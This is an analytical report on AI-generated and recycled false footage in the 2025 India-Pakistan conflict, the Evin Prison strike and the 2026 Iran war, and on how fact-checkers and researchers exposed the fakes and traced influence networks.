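Exposing the video did not settle whether Pakistan had lost any jets. On 8 May, Indian readers could find the false Pakistani admission in newspapers, but India's government had not acknowledged any losses of its own. Its Press Information Bureau listed as false a China Daily story that at least three Indian jets had crashed in Kashmir. The number may have been wrong, but Clary's paper cites a Washington Post investigation that found two crash sites there and a third in Indian Punjab. ISD notes that India did not confirm losing jets until almost a month after the fighting began.

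### Synthetic, recycled and purely verbal claims

*Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025), a report by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate in Washington, contains the largest set of false posts from the conflict. The researchers collected 1,200 posts from several platforms and examined 437 on X. Of those 437 posts, 179 (41%) came from verified accounts and only 73 (17%) carried a Community Note. The researchers did not publish totals for each type of falsehood, but they found that recycled footage was the most common on both sides. They started from claims that fact-checkers had already examined, so their figures cannot show what share of all posts about the war were false.

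The view counts allow a rough comparison:

| Type | False item | Views of one post | Community Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic image | Rawalpindi's stadium in ruins | 9.6 million | None |
| Synthetic video | Chaudhry admitting the loss of two jets | 825,000 | None |
| Synthetic video | President Trump threatening to "erase Pakistan" | 793,000 | Within a day |
| Recycled footage | A plane crash in Philadelphia, shown as an attack on Karachi | 2.9 million | Within 40 minutes |
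| Recycled footage | A video game clip in a montage posted by Pakistan's government | 2.4 million | After more than 20 hours |
| Recycled footage | A flight simulator, shown as Pakistani jets falling over Bhuj in India | 2.2 million | Not recorded |
| Verbal claim | Karachi's port "in ashes" | 2 million | None |

The most viewed item was a synthetic still image. The synthetic videos with recorded view counts reached less than a third of the audience of the most viewed recycled clip, and they showed famous men talking. Forgers who wanted combat video mostly took it from Gaza, old accidents or video games. Google released Veo 3, which could generate video with matching sound, on 20 May, ten days after the ceasefire.

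Synthetic speech has since become routine in the rivalry. BOOM's *A Nuclear Rivalry Enters The Deepfake Era* reports that BOOM published more than 30 fact-checks of synthetic media between the conflict and December 2025, and that India's military chiefs were regular targets. Pamposh Raina, who runs a deepfake analysis unit in India, said her team came to expect a manipulated version of any statement the chiefs made.

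### Television and the invented attack on Karachi

Television was probably a larger problem than synthetic video. On the evening of 8 May a Hindu nationalist account on X claimed that Karachi's port had been destroyed. ISD found that at least ten Indian news channels then reported an attack based on such posts. Several outlets illustrated the story with a photograph of a 2023 naval drill, and Kiren Rijiju, an Indian cabinet minister, shared one of their posts. On 9 May the port's own X account announced "heavy damage" in a post the port later blamed on hackers, so anyone who checked the story there would have found it confirmed.

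According to South Asian Voices, a website on the region's security, the attack had not happened, though India's navy later said it had prepared one. The false report frightened people in Karachi and Peshawar. Once the panic faded, some residents posted videos of themselves drinking tea outdoors beside the Indian headlines.

Other false reports did not rely on footage, such as announcements that Pakistan's army chief was under arrest and that India had taken Islamabad. On 9 May an anchor on Times Now Navbharat clapped as he told viewers that Indian forces had entered Pakistan, according to the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* (2025). Geolocation and image searches can't check claims like these. Someone has to ask people in the area, but India had ordered X to block about 8,000 accounts, many of them belonging to influential Pakistanis and Kashmiris.

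The footage that channels showed was often old. Aaj Tak, one of the largest Hindi news channels, presented a 2023 recording of Israeli strikes on Gaza as Indian missiles hitting Bahawalpur. Two days later it presented 2021 footage of Israel's Iron Dome as the defence of an Indian city. An image search was enough to expose both. Global Voices' *Fake visuals, defamed civilians, and fabricated wars* describes these cases. It also summarises a June 2025 Washington Post investigation, which reported that news anchors had relayed unchecked messages from WhatsApp groups linked to the government. An anonymous Indian security official told the Post that spreading misinformation had been a deliberate tactic.

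Pakistani officials and state media also spread false claims. Newslaundry's *Fake pilots, fake missiles, fake news* (2025) notes that the state news agency reported that an Indian S-400 air-defence system had been destroyed, a claim for which Clary found almost no public evidence. Ishaq Dar, the deputy prime minister and foreign minister, passed on a fabricated Daily Telegraph article that called Pakistan's air force "king of the skies".

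Nobody has measured how many people saw the false broadcasts, so the comparison with synthetic video is a judgement. But almost half of Indian internet users get news from television, and an anchor and a "breaking news" banner gave authority to whatever the channels repeated. The fake admission gained authority in a similar way, because it reached many people through established newspapers and a television channel.

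### Did false reports change any military decision?

Most people who tracked the false reports thought them dangerous. South Asian Voices argues that they inflame the public, push leaders into positions they cannot easily abandon, and could provoke an armed response to a threat that does not exist. India's home ministry warned that dramatised television coverage could hinder the emergency services.

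There is little evidence that fake footage influenced any commander's decisions. Each major escalation followed a real attack. An Indian air marshal said India's strikes on 10 May were a response to "relentless attacks" by Pakistani drones. Dar told Reuters, in an article that BusinessWorld carried, that the raid on Nur Khan "left us with no option but to retaliate". McClafferty (2026), in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former soldiers from both countries and concluded that the escalation was mainly deliberate, though each side misread the other. The United States became more involved on 9 May because of intelligence that alarmed its officials.

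One weakness of this evidence is that no minister would admit to ordering a strike because of something on television. Public pressure is also harder to trace than an order, and it did not clearly push towards war. Jency Jacob, BOOM's managing editor, told the Reuters Institute that official pictures of the first Indian strikes "somehow satisfied Indian audiences", who at first felt little need for fakes. People who believe their side has already won may accept a ceasefire more readily, or they may feel cheated by it. Both governments declared victory and stopped fighting within a day of the wildest broadcasts.

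Official statements are more likely than false footage to have fed the escalation. In a short public statement, a Pakistani military spokesman falsely denied the drone attacks of 7–8 and 8–9 May. Videos and later debris show Indian air defences firing at something on both nights. Pakistanis who believed the denial saw India's counterattack on 8 May as a second unprovoked attack. Clary reports that some members of the Pakistani elite complained privately that day that their government should have hit back sooner.

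At about 1:45 a.m. Pakistan time on 10 May, the same spokesman said that India had fired six ballistic missiles that landed in India, five of them on the city of Amritsar. Clary found no evidence for this. He suggests that Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for launching ballistic missiles itself, or may have misread signs of a coming Indian attack. McClafferty's chronology makes a misreading somewhat more plausible, because it puts the start of India's strikes on the air bases at 1:10 a.m., 35 minutes before the announcement. But Indian officials said that Pakistani missiles were arriving from about that time, and the order of fire is still in dispute.

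The most alarming rumour spread mainly after the ceasefire. On the night of 12 May, several large Indian accounts posted near-identical reports of a radiation emergency in Pakistan, illustrated with hospital photographs from the Covid-19 pandemic. The posts added to a story that India had bombed a nuclear store in the Kirana Hills. India's air force denied it, and one video offered as proof dated from 2015. The story resurfaced in August 2026, when Daily Pakistan's *India denied knowing about Pakistan's Nuclear Facility at Kirana Hills* (2026) reported that a retired Indian general had contradicted India's claim that it did not know of a nuclear facility there. Even if the facility exists, that does not show that India struck it.

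### The missile of March 2022

An incoming missile is harder for a government to judge than a report about its own port, because radar shows the missile's path but not the reason for its launch. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a supersonic cruise missile, reportedly a BrahMos, which came down near Mian Channu in Pakistan's Punjab province. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's military said it had tracked the missile from launch. The flight lasted about seven minutes, less than four of them in Pakistani airspace.

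Fact-checkers exposed the spokesman video quickly, but BOOM's expert finding still came at least 13 hours after the video appeared. In those seven minutes, Pakistan's commanders could rely only on their own sensors and their expectations about India.

Pakistan did not retaliate. Bloomberg later reported that Pakistan had prepared a similar missile but held back because something about the launch seemed wrong. A single unarmed missile, fired when the two countries were not in a crisis, looked more like an accident than an attack. On the night of 9–10 May 2025, India was firing BrahMos missiles on purpose, and a stray one would have looked like part of the raid.

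India's silence made the 2022 accident more dangerous. Its air force must have known about the launch almost at once, yet Pakistan complained that nobody had used the hotline between the two militaries. Pakistan made the incident public on 10 March. India admitted it on 11 March, two days after the launch, and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August 2022 it dismissed three air force officers.

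| | Spokesman video, 2025 | Accidental missile, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 8 May: an altered video of a press conference from December 2024 appears | 9 March, early evening: the missile lands in Pakistan |
| First public claim | 8 May, posts on X saying that Pakistan has admitted losing two jets | 10 March, Pakistan's military |
| Leaders' main decision | None known to rest on the video | 9 March: Pakistan does not retaliate |
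| A government privately learns the truth | 8 May: Pakistan, as soon as it sees the video | 9 March: India, probably within minutes |
| First reliable public finding | 9 May, 1:15 p.m. Indian time at the latest | 11 March, India's admission |

The verification time for the spokesman video was between 13 and 37 hours, depending on when on 8 May it first appeared, or possibly less if the earliest fact-checks came out that day. India's air force could compare the supposed admission with its own records of the fighting, so its commanders did not need the video to learn whether they had shot down two jets. Pakistan's disclosure delay is unclear because the fact-checks do not record when, or whether, its military formally disowned the clip.

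## Evin Prison, June 2025: a fabricated clip of a real air strike

Fact-checkers could disprove the Pakistani spokesman's admission by showing that he had never made it, but that method doesn't work on a fake video of a real event. On 23 June 2025, the day before the ceasefire in the war between Israel and Iran, Israeli aircraft bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. Israel's military confirmed the strike that day, and Iran's judiciary also confirmed it. Iranian authorities said 80 people died. The best-known video of the raid is a six-second black-and-white clip that looks like security-camera footage and shows the prison's entrance blowing apart. Someone probably made it from an old photograph.

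### The raid and the clip, minute by minute

*We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the raid and the posts that accompanied it. Four of the five researchers wrote for Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital threats. The fifth, Darren Linvill, co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University. The paper takes the raid's start and end times from Human Rights Watch, which worked them out from satellite images, heat readings, informed sources and early videos.

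| Tehran time, 23 June | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:17 | The strikes begin |
| 11:52 | An X account in the network that the researchers later exposed reports an explosion at Evin |
| 12:05:43 | A second account in the network, @KarNiloufar, posts the clip |
| 12:06 | Someone outside the network posts the first genuine video of the aftermath that the researchers could find on X |
| 12:09 | A related account posts a different AI-generated video, of the prison burning |
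| 12:18 | The strikes end |
| 12:36 | The network starts telling people to go to Evin and free the prisoners |
| About 13:05 | Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, posts the clip |

The clip's time, 08:35:43 UTC, comes from the metadata of the X post. The 11:52 post, which is easy to confuse with it, was a text post from a different account.

The clip may have been on Telegram before it was on X. GetReal, a company that detects deepfakes, traced the earliest copy to a Telegram channel called Iran Human Rights Society, whose post read "Now is the time to help the prisoners". Australia's ABC NEWS Verify reported this in an article that Airwars archived, but gave no time for the Telegram post. The clip was therefore finished no later than 12:05:43.

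### Why newsrooms accepted it

Sa'ar added the words "¡Viva la libertad, carajo!" ("Long live freedom, damn it!"). The New York Times, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD used or cited the clip, according to *Fact check* (2025) from DW, Germany's international broadcaster. *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* (Alimardani and Gregory, 2025) adds Sky News. The Times, the BBC and ARD later removed the footage and told their readers so.

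The clip passed all the usual quick checks. The attack was real and Israel had announced it. The gate in the clip matched the one on Google Street View. A senior Israeli minister had posted the clip, and an editor might well expect him to have footage of his own country's strike.

Confirming that Israel bombed Evin does little to show whether a clip of the strike is real, because news of the raid makes both real footage and fakes more likely to appear. The match with Street View also proved little, because the forger had probably started from a photograph of the real gate.

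A fake video of a real event can still mislead people about how it happened. The clip shows one neat explosion at a gate. According to Alimardani and Gregory of WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, the bombs killed or injured prisoners, visiting relatives, people posting bail, nearby residents and commuters. Human rights organisations condemned the attack as a serious violation of the laws of war, a charge that depends on the harm to these people, which the clip does not show.

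### What gave it away

The best evidence that the clip was fabricated is a photograph that Voice of America's Persian service published in May 2023 and that had apparently been on X since that January. DW found that both images show the same tiles missing to the left of the entrance and the same bare shrubs in the corner. The shrubs should have been in leaf in June, as they are in pictures taken after the raid. The clip also shows a smaller part of the same view, so a genuine security camera would have had to be almost exactly where the photographer stood. Alimardani and Gregory traced the images to an article from 2021, which would make them older still.

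Hany Farid, a Berkeley forensics expert and GetReal co-founder, thought it more likely that someone had given the photograph to an AI image-to-video generator. Other, weaker clues also suggested AI generation. The straight lines of a door wobble during the blast, and CBS News' *AI-generated videos are fueling falsehoods about Iran-Israel conflict, researchers say* mentions an incorrect sign above the door. The label "CAMERA 07" is in English, but many security cameras sold worldwide use English labels.

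Imitating a security camera made the clip easier to fake and harder to expose. Viewers expect such footage to be grainy, silent and colourless, so missing detail doesn't make them suspicious. Converting a colour photograph to black and white also makes it harder to find with an image search. Because a fixed camera never turns, the forger didn't need to show any of the prison beyond the edges of the photograph. The clip lasted six seconds, which was short enough for the generators of the time to produce in one take. Farid said the image quality was too poor for forensic analysis or for GetReal's detection models, so the case against the clip rested on the old photograph and on what people could see.

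Farid made his doubts public on 24 June, the day after the raid. ABC NEWS Verify reported them but said only that the clip may have been AI-generated "or manipulated in some other way". On 27 June DW called it probably AI-generated. BBC Persian called it "fabricated". A month after the raid, with support from WITNESS's expert panel, Alimardani and Gregory still called it only "likely" AI-generated. Fittarelli and colleagues dropped the qualification in October. The evidence that the clip began as an old photograph is strong. Whether AI software animated it is less certain, since an editor could add an explosion to a still with ordinary visual-effects tools, but the clip is false either way.

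Another video from the same war shows how important it was to find that photograph. On 15 June Iranian state media circulated what looked like a recording of a security-camera screen, showing a strike on Borhan Street in the Tajrish neighbourhood of Tehran. The strike and its victims were real. Some of the WITNESS panel's tools found signs of generative AI, and the panel's experts noticed physical inconsistencies, but BBC Verify and Farid found no conclusive sign of a fake. Nobody produced an original, and it was still unclear whether the video was fake when Alimardani and Gregory wrote about it six weeks later.

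### The PRISONBREAK network

Linvill's team at Clemson noticed the accounts because of how they shared the Evin clip. Days after the raid, Linvill told CBS News that a coordinated network was spreading such videos and that it wasn't clear who was behind them. His team had found 37 X accounts that posted at the same hours, used identical strings of hashtags and had stolen or faceless profile pictures. Citizen Lab continued the investigation and listed 53 accounts, which it named PRISONBREAK.

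Almost all of the accounts were created in 2023, but they published 99.5% of their posts after January 2025. About half had registered with email addresses from the same unidentified domain. At least three-quarters of the posts came from X's desktop site, whereas most people use X on a phone. Activity rose at about 9:30 a.m. Tehran time and fell after 6:30 p.m., roughly matching office hours.

The accounts posted a mixture of synthetic and recycled material. Some cropped other people's videos of Iranians chanting at night and claimed to have filmed them in their own streets. Others posted invented BBC Persian reports, one of which included the Evin clip, and the BBC confirmed it had not made them. From this evidence, Fittarelli and colleagues concluded with high confidence that the accounts were fake and that a professional team ran them.

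The researchers were less sure about @TelAviv_Tehran, the account that posted the burning prison at 12:09. It openly uses an AI-generated presenter and promotes friendship between Israelis and Iranians. They examined 83 of the accounts that had reposted one of its messages and judged that 70 were selling engagement. All 70 had also promoted PRISONBREAK posts, so the researchers concluded with medium confidence that the network and this account were coordinating.

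### What the timing proves

Fittarelli and colleagues take the clip's appearance during the raid as a sign that its makers knew about the attack in advance. The timing alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because the clip appeared 48 minutes after the first strike and the photograph was already online. A forger who heard the explosions, or read about them, had time to feed the photograph to a generator several times. The researchers accept that a professional group might have managed this without warning, though they think it less likely. A team that had prepared in advance could also have posted the clip sooner, unless it was waiting for a bomb to hit the gate.

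Other posts strengthen the case that the clip was prepared in advance. Within an hour of the last strike, @KarNiloufar posted a second, professionally edited video that combined AI imagery with what seemed to be real footage of guards abusing prisoners. Making both videos without preparation would have been harder than making one. The network had also posted at least nine images and videos of supposed chaos in Iran on 13 June, as the first Israeli bombs fell, so the timing at Evin was not a single lucky guess.

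*Israel and Iran Usher in New Era of Psychological Warfare*, a July 2025 New York Times article by Myers, Odenheimer and Solomon, reported that posts in Persian had foreshadowed the attack in the hours before it. Such posts would come close to proving foreknowledge, but the article does not identify them, and the earliest reference to an explosion at Evin that Fittarelli and colleagues found in the network came 35 minutes after the raid began.

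After the first strikes on Tehran ten days earlier, genuine pictures appeared before fakes. At Evin, the fake clip was on X a minute before the first genuine video the researchers could find on the platform, so early appearance is not a sign that a video is real.

### Who ran the network

Fittarelli and colleagues tried to identify the operator using analysis of competing hypotheses, an intelligence method. Analysts list the evidence and mark whether each item fits each explanation, paying most attention to what does not fit. The three candidates were the Israeli government or a contractor working for it, the US government, and some other government. All ten items of evidence fitted Israel, while one counted against the United States and five against another government. The researchers rated the likelihood as high for Israel, medium-high for the United States and low for another government,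 but said they could not attribute the network conclusively. The ratings are best read as a ranking, since two rival explanations cannot both be more likely than not.

The tally of ten items somewhat overstates the case. Skill with AI tools and fluent Persian fit all three candidates, so they don't help distinguish between them. "Prior knowledge" of Israeli attacks and posts synchronised with those attacks are listed separately, but the first is mostly inferred from the second. Another item is Sa'ar's post, which he had not retracted when the researchers published, but editors in London and New York had picked up the same clip without any link to its makers. The remaining evidence is still considerable. The network was active during Middle Eastern office hours, had links to a pro-Israel account, posted in step with Israel's bombing, and resembled other campaigns that investigators had attributed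 to Israel.

All three candidates were governments. Ynet's *How an alleged Israeli AI influence campaign attempted to ignite revolution* raises two more possibilities, an Iranian opposition group exploiting the war and an Iranian intelligence operation to lure dissidents into the open. An opposition group could have made the clip, and the Telegram post fits that idea, but it is harder to see why such a group would leave dozens of accounts idle for more than a year and then run them in shifts.

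Later reporting makes Israeli involvement more plausible without proving it. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that two Israeli newspapers, Haaretz and TheMarker, had described a separate Persian-language campaign run from Israel and funded by a private body that receives government support. In a May 2026 interview published in *Secret Mossad branch revealed* (Ilnai, 2026), the founder of an influence branch at the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, said his branch had leaked blurred photographs of Israeli agents inside Iran on the first day of the June 2025 war. The article also describes fictitious accounts and AI-made influencers that the Mossad prepared for the next war, in 2026. It does not mention the Evin clip, and it states that overthrowing the regime was not a Mossad objective in June 2025, although overthrowing the regime was PRISONBREAK's main message. If the network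 was Israeli, another agency or a contractor may have run it.

The Israeli military declined to answer questions from Myers and colleagues about psychological operations, and the Israeli embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers say Israeli government likely behind AI-generated disinfo campaign in Iran*. Citizen Lab sent X the list of accounts on 30 September 2025 and had received no reply when it published two days later.

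### The five times

| | Evin Prison (Tehran time) |
|---|---|
| Event | 23 June 2025, 11:17 to 12:18: the raid |
| First public claim | 11:52, the network's first post about an explosion; 12:05 for the clip on X |
| Leaders' main decision | None known to rest on the clip; Israel had already decided to bomb the prison |
| A government privately learns the truth | Israel knew about the raid beforehand; nobody has established when it learned that the clip was false |
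| First reliable public finding | The raid: 23 June, Israel's confirmation. The clip: 24 June, GetReal's match with the old photograph |

Verifying the raid took less than a day, and checking the clip took between one and two. Attributing the clip took 101 days, until 2 October, and established only who was likely responsible. A government that wanted to punish the maker of such a fake would have had to act without knowing who it was, or rely on intelligence it could not disclose.

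Residents of Tehran had the least time to decide how to respond. From 12:36, eighteen minutes after the last strike, the network urged them to go to the prison and assured them that the area was safe. Few people seem to have noticed. Apart from the second @KarNiloufar video, which had 46,000 views, the posts got almost no response, and Iran had only partly restored the internet after cutting it off on 18 June. Citizen Lab's *Prison Break* (2025), a notice for a podcast interview, quotes the lead researcher, Alberto Fittarelli, as saying that the campaign "never had any traction in real life". On the afternoon of the strikes, Iranian security forces took control of the prison and moved the prisoners elsewhere.

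## The burning aircraft carrier, March 2026: false footage that reached a president

Newsrooms in London and New York ran the Evin clip, and an Israeli minister posted it. In the next war, false footage of a burning American aircraft carrier reached the president of the United States. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. By the next day, Iran's Revolutionary Guard, a branch of its armed forces, was claiming to have hit the carrier USS Abraham Lincoln with ballistic missiles, and clips of a burning carrier were spreading on social media, although the Lincoln was not on fire.

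### Where the clips came from

The first clip that fact-checkers exposed was eight months old. An X account posted the 13-second video on 1 March with a caption saying that four ballistic missiles had been enough for the ship. Lead Stories, an American fact-checking site, found the same video in a post from 23 June 2025, captioned as an Iranian attack on an American carrier in the Red Sea, so the video could not show an attack in 2026. Duke (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show U.S. Aircraft Carrier Abraham Lincoln On Fire*, suggested that it might come from Arma 3, a military simulation game, but could not prove it. Soch Fact Check could not confirm this either.

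An X post with another clip claimed that Iranian missiles had sunk the Lincoln in the Persian Gulf, and by midday on 2 March the post had 8 million views. In *Video Does NOT Show Iranian Missile Striking Or Sinking U.S.S. 'Abraham Lincoln'*, the oldest copy Malashenko (2026) found was posted on TikTok on 28 February, the first day of the war. Its Arabic caption put the ship in the Red Sea, but news reports put it in the Arabian Sea. A watermark in the TikTok version led to an account with no public posts.

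Fact-checkers therefore had to examine the picture. Objects that look like parked aircraft from a distance merge into a single mass with fused wings as the clip goes on. In *Videos do not show missile strike on USS Abraham Lincoln* for PolitiFact, Tuquero (2026) used a stronger test, comparing the deck with photographs of the real ship. Associated Press photographs from May 2019 and January 2026 show empty deck on both sides of the painted lines that mark the runway. In the clip, that strip of deck is missing on one side, and the ship's edge there is clean, so an explosion had not torn it away.

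The method is geolocation applied to a ship. A deck's layout, like a street plan, changes little over the years, and photographers have recorded it from many angles. A forger who wants a generic burning carrier is unlikely to reproduce the layout correctly. But the comparison shows only that the vessel is not the Lincoln, not how someone made the clip. Tuquero later used it as an example of AI imagery, while Malashenko thought its blurriness typical of disguised Arma 3 footage and could not rule out AI. The test would also fail if a forger gave a video generator a real photograph of the Lincoln, as the maker of the Evin clip probably did with the prison gate.

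One clip was certainly synthetic, because its maker had labelled it "10000% ai generated". In late March, Sharon (2026), in *Iran attacks US aircraft carrier?*, traced the video of a smoking ship to a post of 27 August 2025 by Nakroos, an Instagram account that advertises AI-made films and commercials. The French news agency AFP also matched a carrier clip to an Instagram post from August 2025, probably the same one, and found that its maker had used Google's Veo 2, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Rejects Iranian Claim It Hit USS Abraham Lincoln*. Google had released Veo 3 three months before that post, so even an outdated generator could produce convincing footage.

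The honest caption stayed on Instagram when other people copied the video. A label inside the picture doesn't necessarily help either. On 22 March the X account of the British politician George Galloway shared a video of supposed fire damage on another carrier, the Gerald R. Ford. The video carried the words "FOOTAGE RENDERED", and Payne (2026) reported in *Video Does NOT Show Damage On USS Gerald R. Ford* that it also contained SynthID, the hidden watermark that Google's AI tools put in their output.

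Other images said to show the Lincoln burning were real pictures of other ships. Alphonso (2026), in *2020 US Navy Ship Fire Shared As Iranian Attack On USS Lincoln*, identified one video as the fire on the USS Bonhomme Richard, an amphibious assault ship that burned in San Diego in July 2020. AFP found that the video was cropped from US Navy footage. Full Fact's *Arma 3 clips and old footage shared as attacks from Yemen* (2024) describes earlier posts that passed off the same fire as a Yemeni attack on the Lincoln, although the ship in the video has the hull number 6 and the Lincoln's is 72. Payne (2026) found in *Photo Does NOT Show Damage To The Deck* that a photograph shared as the Lincoln's damaged deck shows repair crews on the USS Forrestal in 1967.

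People have since begun to reuse old synthetic clips as they do old footage of real events. In September 2026, an AI clip that had been online since at least March recirculated as footage of a new Iranian strike in the Sea of Oman, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows American Carrier On Fire After Iranian Missile Attack* (2026). Lead Stories' *Old Video Does NOT Show Iranian Attack On U.S. Aircraft Carrier* (2026) describes another reuse on 3 November. An image search can expose both kinds of reuse.

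### The president's phone call

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, denied the Iranian claim on 1 March. It said the missiles "didn't even come close" and posted a photograph and a video of the ship without the damage shown in the clips. The next day it denied a claim that Iran had sunk a carrier. But on 14 March a spokesman for Iran's armed forces said the Lincoln had been "neutralized", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims Iran used AI to fake footage of US carrier* (2026).

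The following evening, President Donald Trump told reporters on Air Force One that Iran had used AI to show pictures of the Lincoln burning, and that "It was never attacked", according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026). On 16 March, at a White House meeting of the Kennedy Center's board, he said for the first time that he had called "the General" to ask about the ship, because "It looks like it's burning down". The general told him it was not burning and nobody had fired a bullet at it. Trump called this "my first glimpse of AI and what they've done with it".

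The official transcript, the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks During a Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026), does not name the general in the conversation itself, but its editors' note lists General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, among the people Trump referred to. Caine is therefore the most likely candidate.

Trump did not say which clip he had seen, or when, and he may instead have seen one of the AI-made still images of the burning ship that were also circulating. He could have made the call at any time between 28 February and midday on 16 March. If he called after 1 March, his own military had already answered his question in public. The general's reply, as Trump told it, conflicts with Central Command's account, which says that Iran did launch missiles. Trump may have simplified the reply, or he may have called before the launch. The story rests on his word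 but is plausible, and it is a rare case of a head of state describing how a false image nearly deceived him.

The check was easy because a state was asking about its own ship. The Lincoln has a crew of at least 3,000 and was launching aircraft throughout. Its officers would certainly report a serious fire and would have no reason to invent one, so their answer is stronger evidence than any number of videos. The general did not need to know who had made the footage, or even to look at it. Robert Farley, a national security specialist at the University of Kentucky, similarly told PolitiFact that people on neighbouring ships would have seen a strike.

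If the footage had shown another country's tanker on fire, a phone call would have settled much less, because Washington would have depended on that country's account or on US satellites and aircraft. A submarine keeping radio silence cannot answer quickly, and neither can a base whose communications have failed, as they might in an attack. An officer may be able to say at once whether a ship is burning but need weeks to establish whose missile hit a building on land. On 15 March, Trump said a strike on an Iranian school on the first day of the war was still under investigation.

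People outside the American government could not call the ship either. They had to rely on Central Command, which had an obvious interest in denying a hit, though indirect evidence helped. Malashenko pointed out that losing a ship with such a large crew would probably have killed many people, yet the United States had counted six dead in the whole war by the end of its third day.

### The real events he called fake

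Trump was right about the carrier, but in the same remarks on 15 March he wrongly claimed that Iran's "kamikaze boats" did not exist and that AI had generated them. He argued that nobody had seen the boats and that American forces would have hit them if they existed. Reuters had already verified images, filmed from the Iraqi port of Basra, of explosive-laden Iranian boats appearing to attack two fuel tankers. At least one crew member died (Cai, 2026, *Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation*).

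He also said that a rally of 250,000 people in support of Iran's new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, was "totally AI generated" and had never taken place. Reuters briefly searched for Western reports with that figure and found none, so the number may well have been wrong. But crowds did gather in Tehran after Khamenei's appointment, and Reuters and many other organisations published news photographs of them. An X account accused the New York Times of publishing an AI-generated picture of one such crowd, but a photojournalist had taken it (Tuquero, 2026, *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation*).

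These mistakes differ from the carrier story in how Trump reached his view. For the carrier, he says, he asked someone who knew. For the boats, he argued only from what he expected to be true, although his navy could presumably have told him about them. For the rally, he said that the footage had surprised him, because he knew how much Iranians hated their leaders, and that he had "found out today" that it was fake. He did not say from whom.

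Trump worked partly against his own interests by calling real events fake, though the liar's dividend often helps a guilty party. He was asking other countries to help protect shipping in the Strait of Hormuz while denying the existence of a weapon that Iran was using against tankers. He may have known privately that the weapon existed. He also wrote that publications that had spread the carrier story should face treason charges, though Reuters found that few Western outlets had picked up Iran's claim.

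### How many fakes there were, and who spread them

The New York Times identified more than 110 AI-generated images and videos about the war in its first two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. That is a minimum, because it includes only the fakes the newspaper's reporters found, and it counts each one once however often people copied it. One fake video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv appeared in over 300 posts and drew tens of millions of views, according to BBC Verify research reported by TechBriefly (2026). A fake of Dubai's Burj Khalifa tower in flames also drew tens of millions, according to Copeland's *AI-generated Iran war videos surge*. A small number of fakes may therefore account for much of the hundreds of millions of total views that BBC Verify estimated.

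AI was still involved in only a minority of the disputes about false posts. Brookings (2026) found more than 5,000 Community Notes on X that mentioned AI between the start of the war and the analysis. Such notes made up 7–8% of all those written over the previous two months, against 1.5% around the 2024 American election. These figures are rough, because a note that mentions AI may be wrong about the post and the search terms included words as broad as "bot". The fivefold rise is more informative than the level. The share of notes that users rated helpful had fallen, and X shows a note to everyone only if it gets that rating.

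Accounts linked to governments spread many of the fakes. One video showed a burning tower in Bahrain, with two cars stuck together and a man's elbow passing through a backpack. The Journal's *State actors are behind much of the visual misinformation* (2026), an Associated Press report, found that accounts associated with the Iranian government had shared it. Iranian missiles had in fact struck buildings in Bahrain, so the fake exaggerated a real campaign. A study by the analytics firm Cyabra found that most of the AI fakes served pro-Iranian propaganda, which does not prove that Iran made them. Russia-aligned accounts also spread a false warning, attributed to Israeli intelligence, for Israelis in Germany and the United States to be careful in public or stay at home.

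Other people spread fakes because X pays for popular posts, and dramatic footage attracts more viewers. On 3 March Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said that users who posted AI-generated footage of armed conflict without disclosing it would lose these payments for 90 days after a first offence and permanently after a second. Brookings doubted that X could enforce this well, because it relies on metadata, which users can remove, and on Community Notes rated "helpful", which are rare. The rule also doesn't cover recycled footage, so it could penalise someone who shared the Nakroos clip as news but not someone who shared the San Diego fire. It also doesn't deter governments that aren't posting for money.

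AI images also reached newspapers through picture agencies. The German news magazine Der Spiegel removed several pictures from its Iran coverage because they were very likely AI-generated. They came from an agency called SalamPix and entered German picture databases through the French agency Abaca Press. Other affected outlets included Die Zeit, the Süddeutsche Zeitung, Stern and the broadcaster WDR. An Iranian photographer admitted that he had passed on images from a Revolutionary Guard platform without labelling them as such. Editors who buy from an established agency usually assume that somebody has checked where the pictures came from, and each business in this chain could make the same assumption about the one before it.

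Genuine pictures were scarcer than in earlier wars because Iran had shut down the internet and satellite companies were delaying or withholding their images. Todd Helmus, who studies information operations at the RAND Corporation, contrasted this with Ukraine, where residents' accounts of the attacks had shaped how the world saw the war.

### Fakes of real attacks, June to November 2026

Later fakes in 2026 often followed real events, as the Evin clip had. On 9 June Trump said that Iran had shot down an American Apache helicopter over the Strait of Hormuz. The next day a pro-government Iranian user posted an AI-generated video of a soldier firing a shoulder-launched missile at a helicopter. It drew more than 5 million views, according to France 24's *Viral video of Iran downing US helicopter was generated by AI* (2026).

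The same thing happened in another war after a Ukrainian drone attack on 16 November, when an Instagram account posted a video of severe damage to the Kerch bridge, which links Russia to occupied Crimea. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video From 'SUETA' Shows Damage To Kerch Strait Bridge* (2026) reports that a detector found Google's SynthID watermark in the video. An Associated Press photograph shows the railway bridge, but the bridge in the video has a different structure and seems built for road traffic. The damage also changes from one scene to the next.

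Then Ukraine attacked again overnight, and by morning news reports appeared to show that the road bridge had collapsed, which Lead Stories had to add to its article. The video was still fake, because it predated the second attack. But anyone who had read the correction on 16 November and concluded that the bridge was safe would have been wrong within hours. During a continuing attack, findings about a target go out of date much faster than findings about a video.

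### The five times

| | The claim that the Lincoln was burning |
|---|---|
| Event | None; Iran had launched missiles towards the ship by 1 March 2026, and they missed |
| First public claim | 28 February, the TikTok clip |
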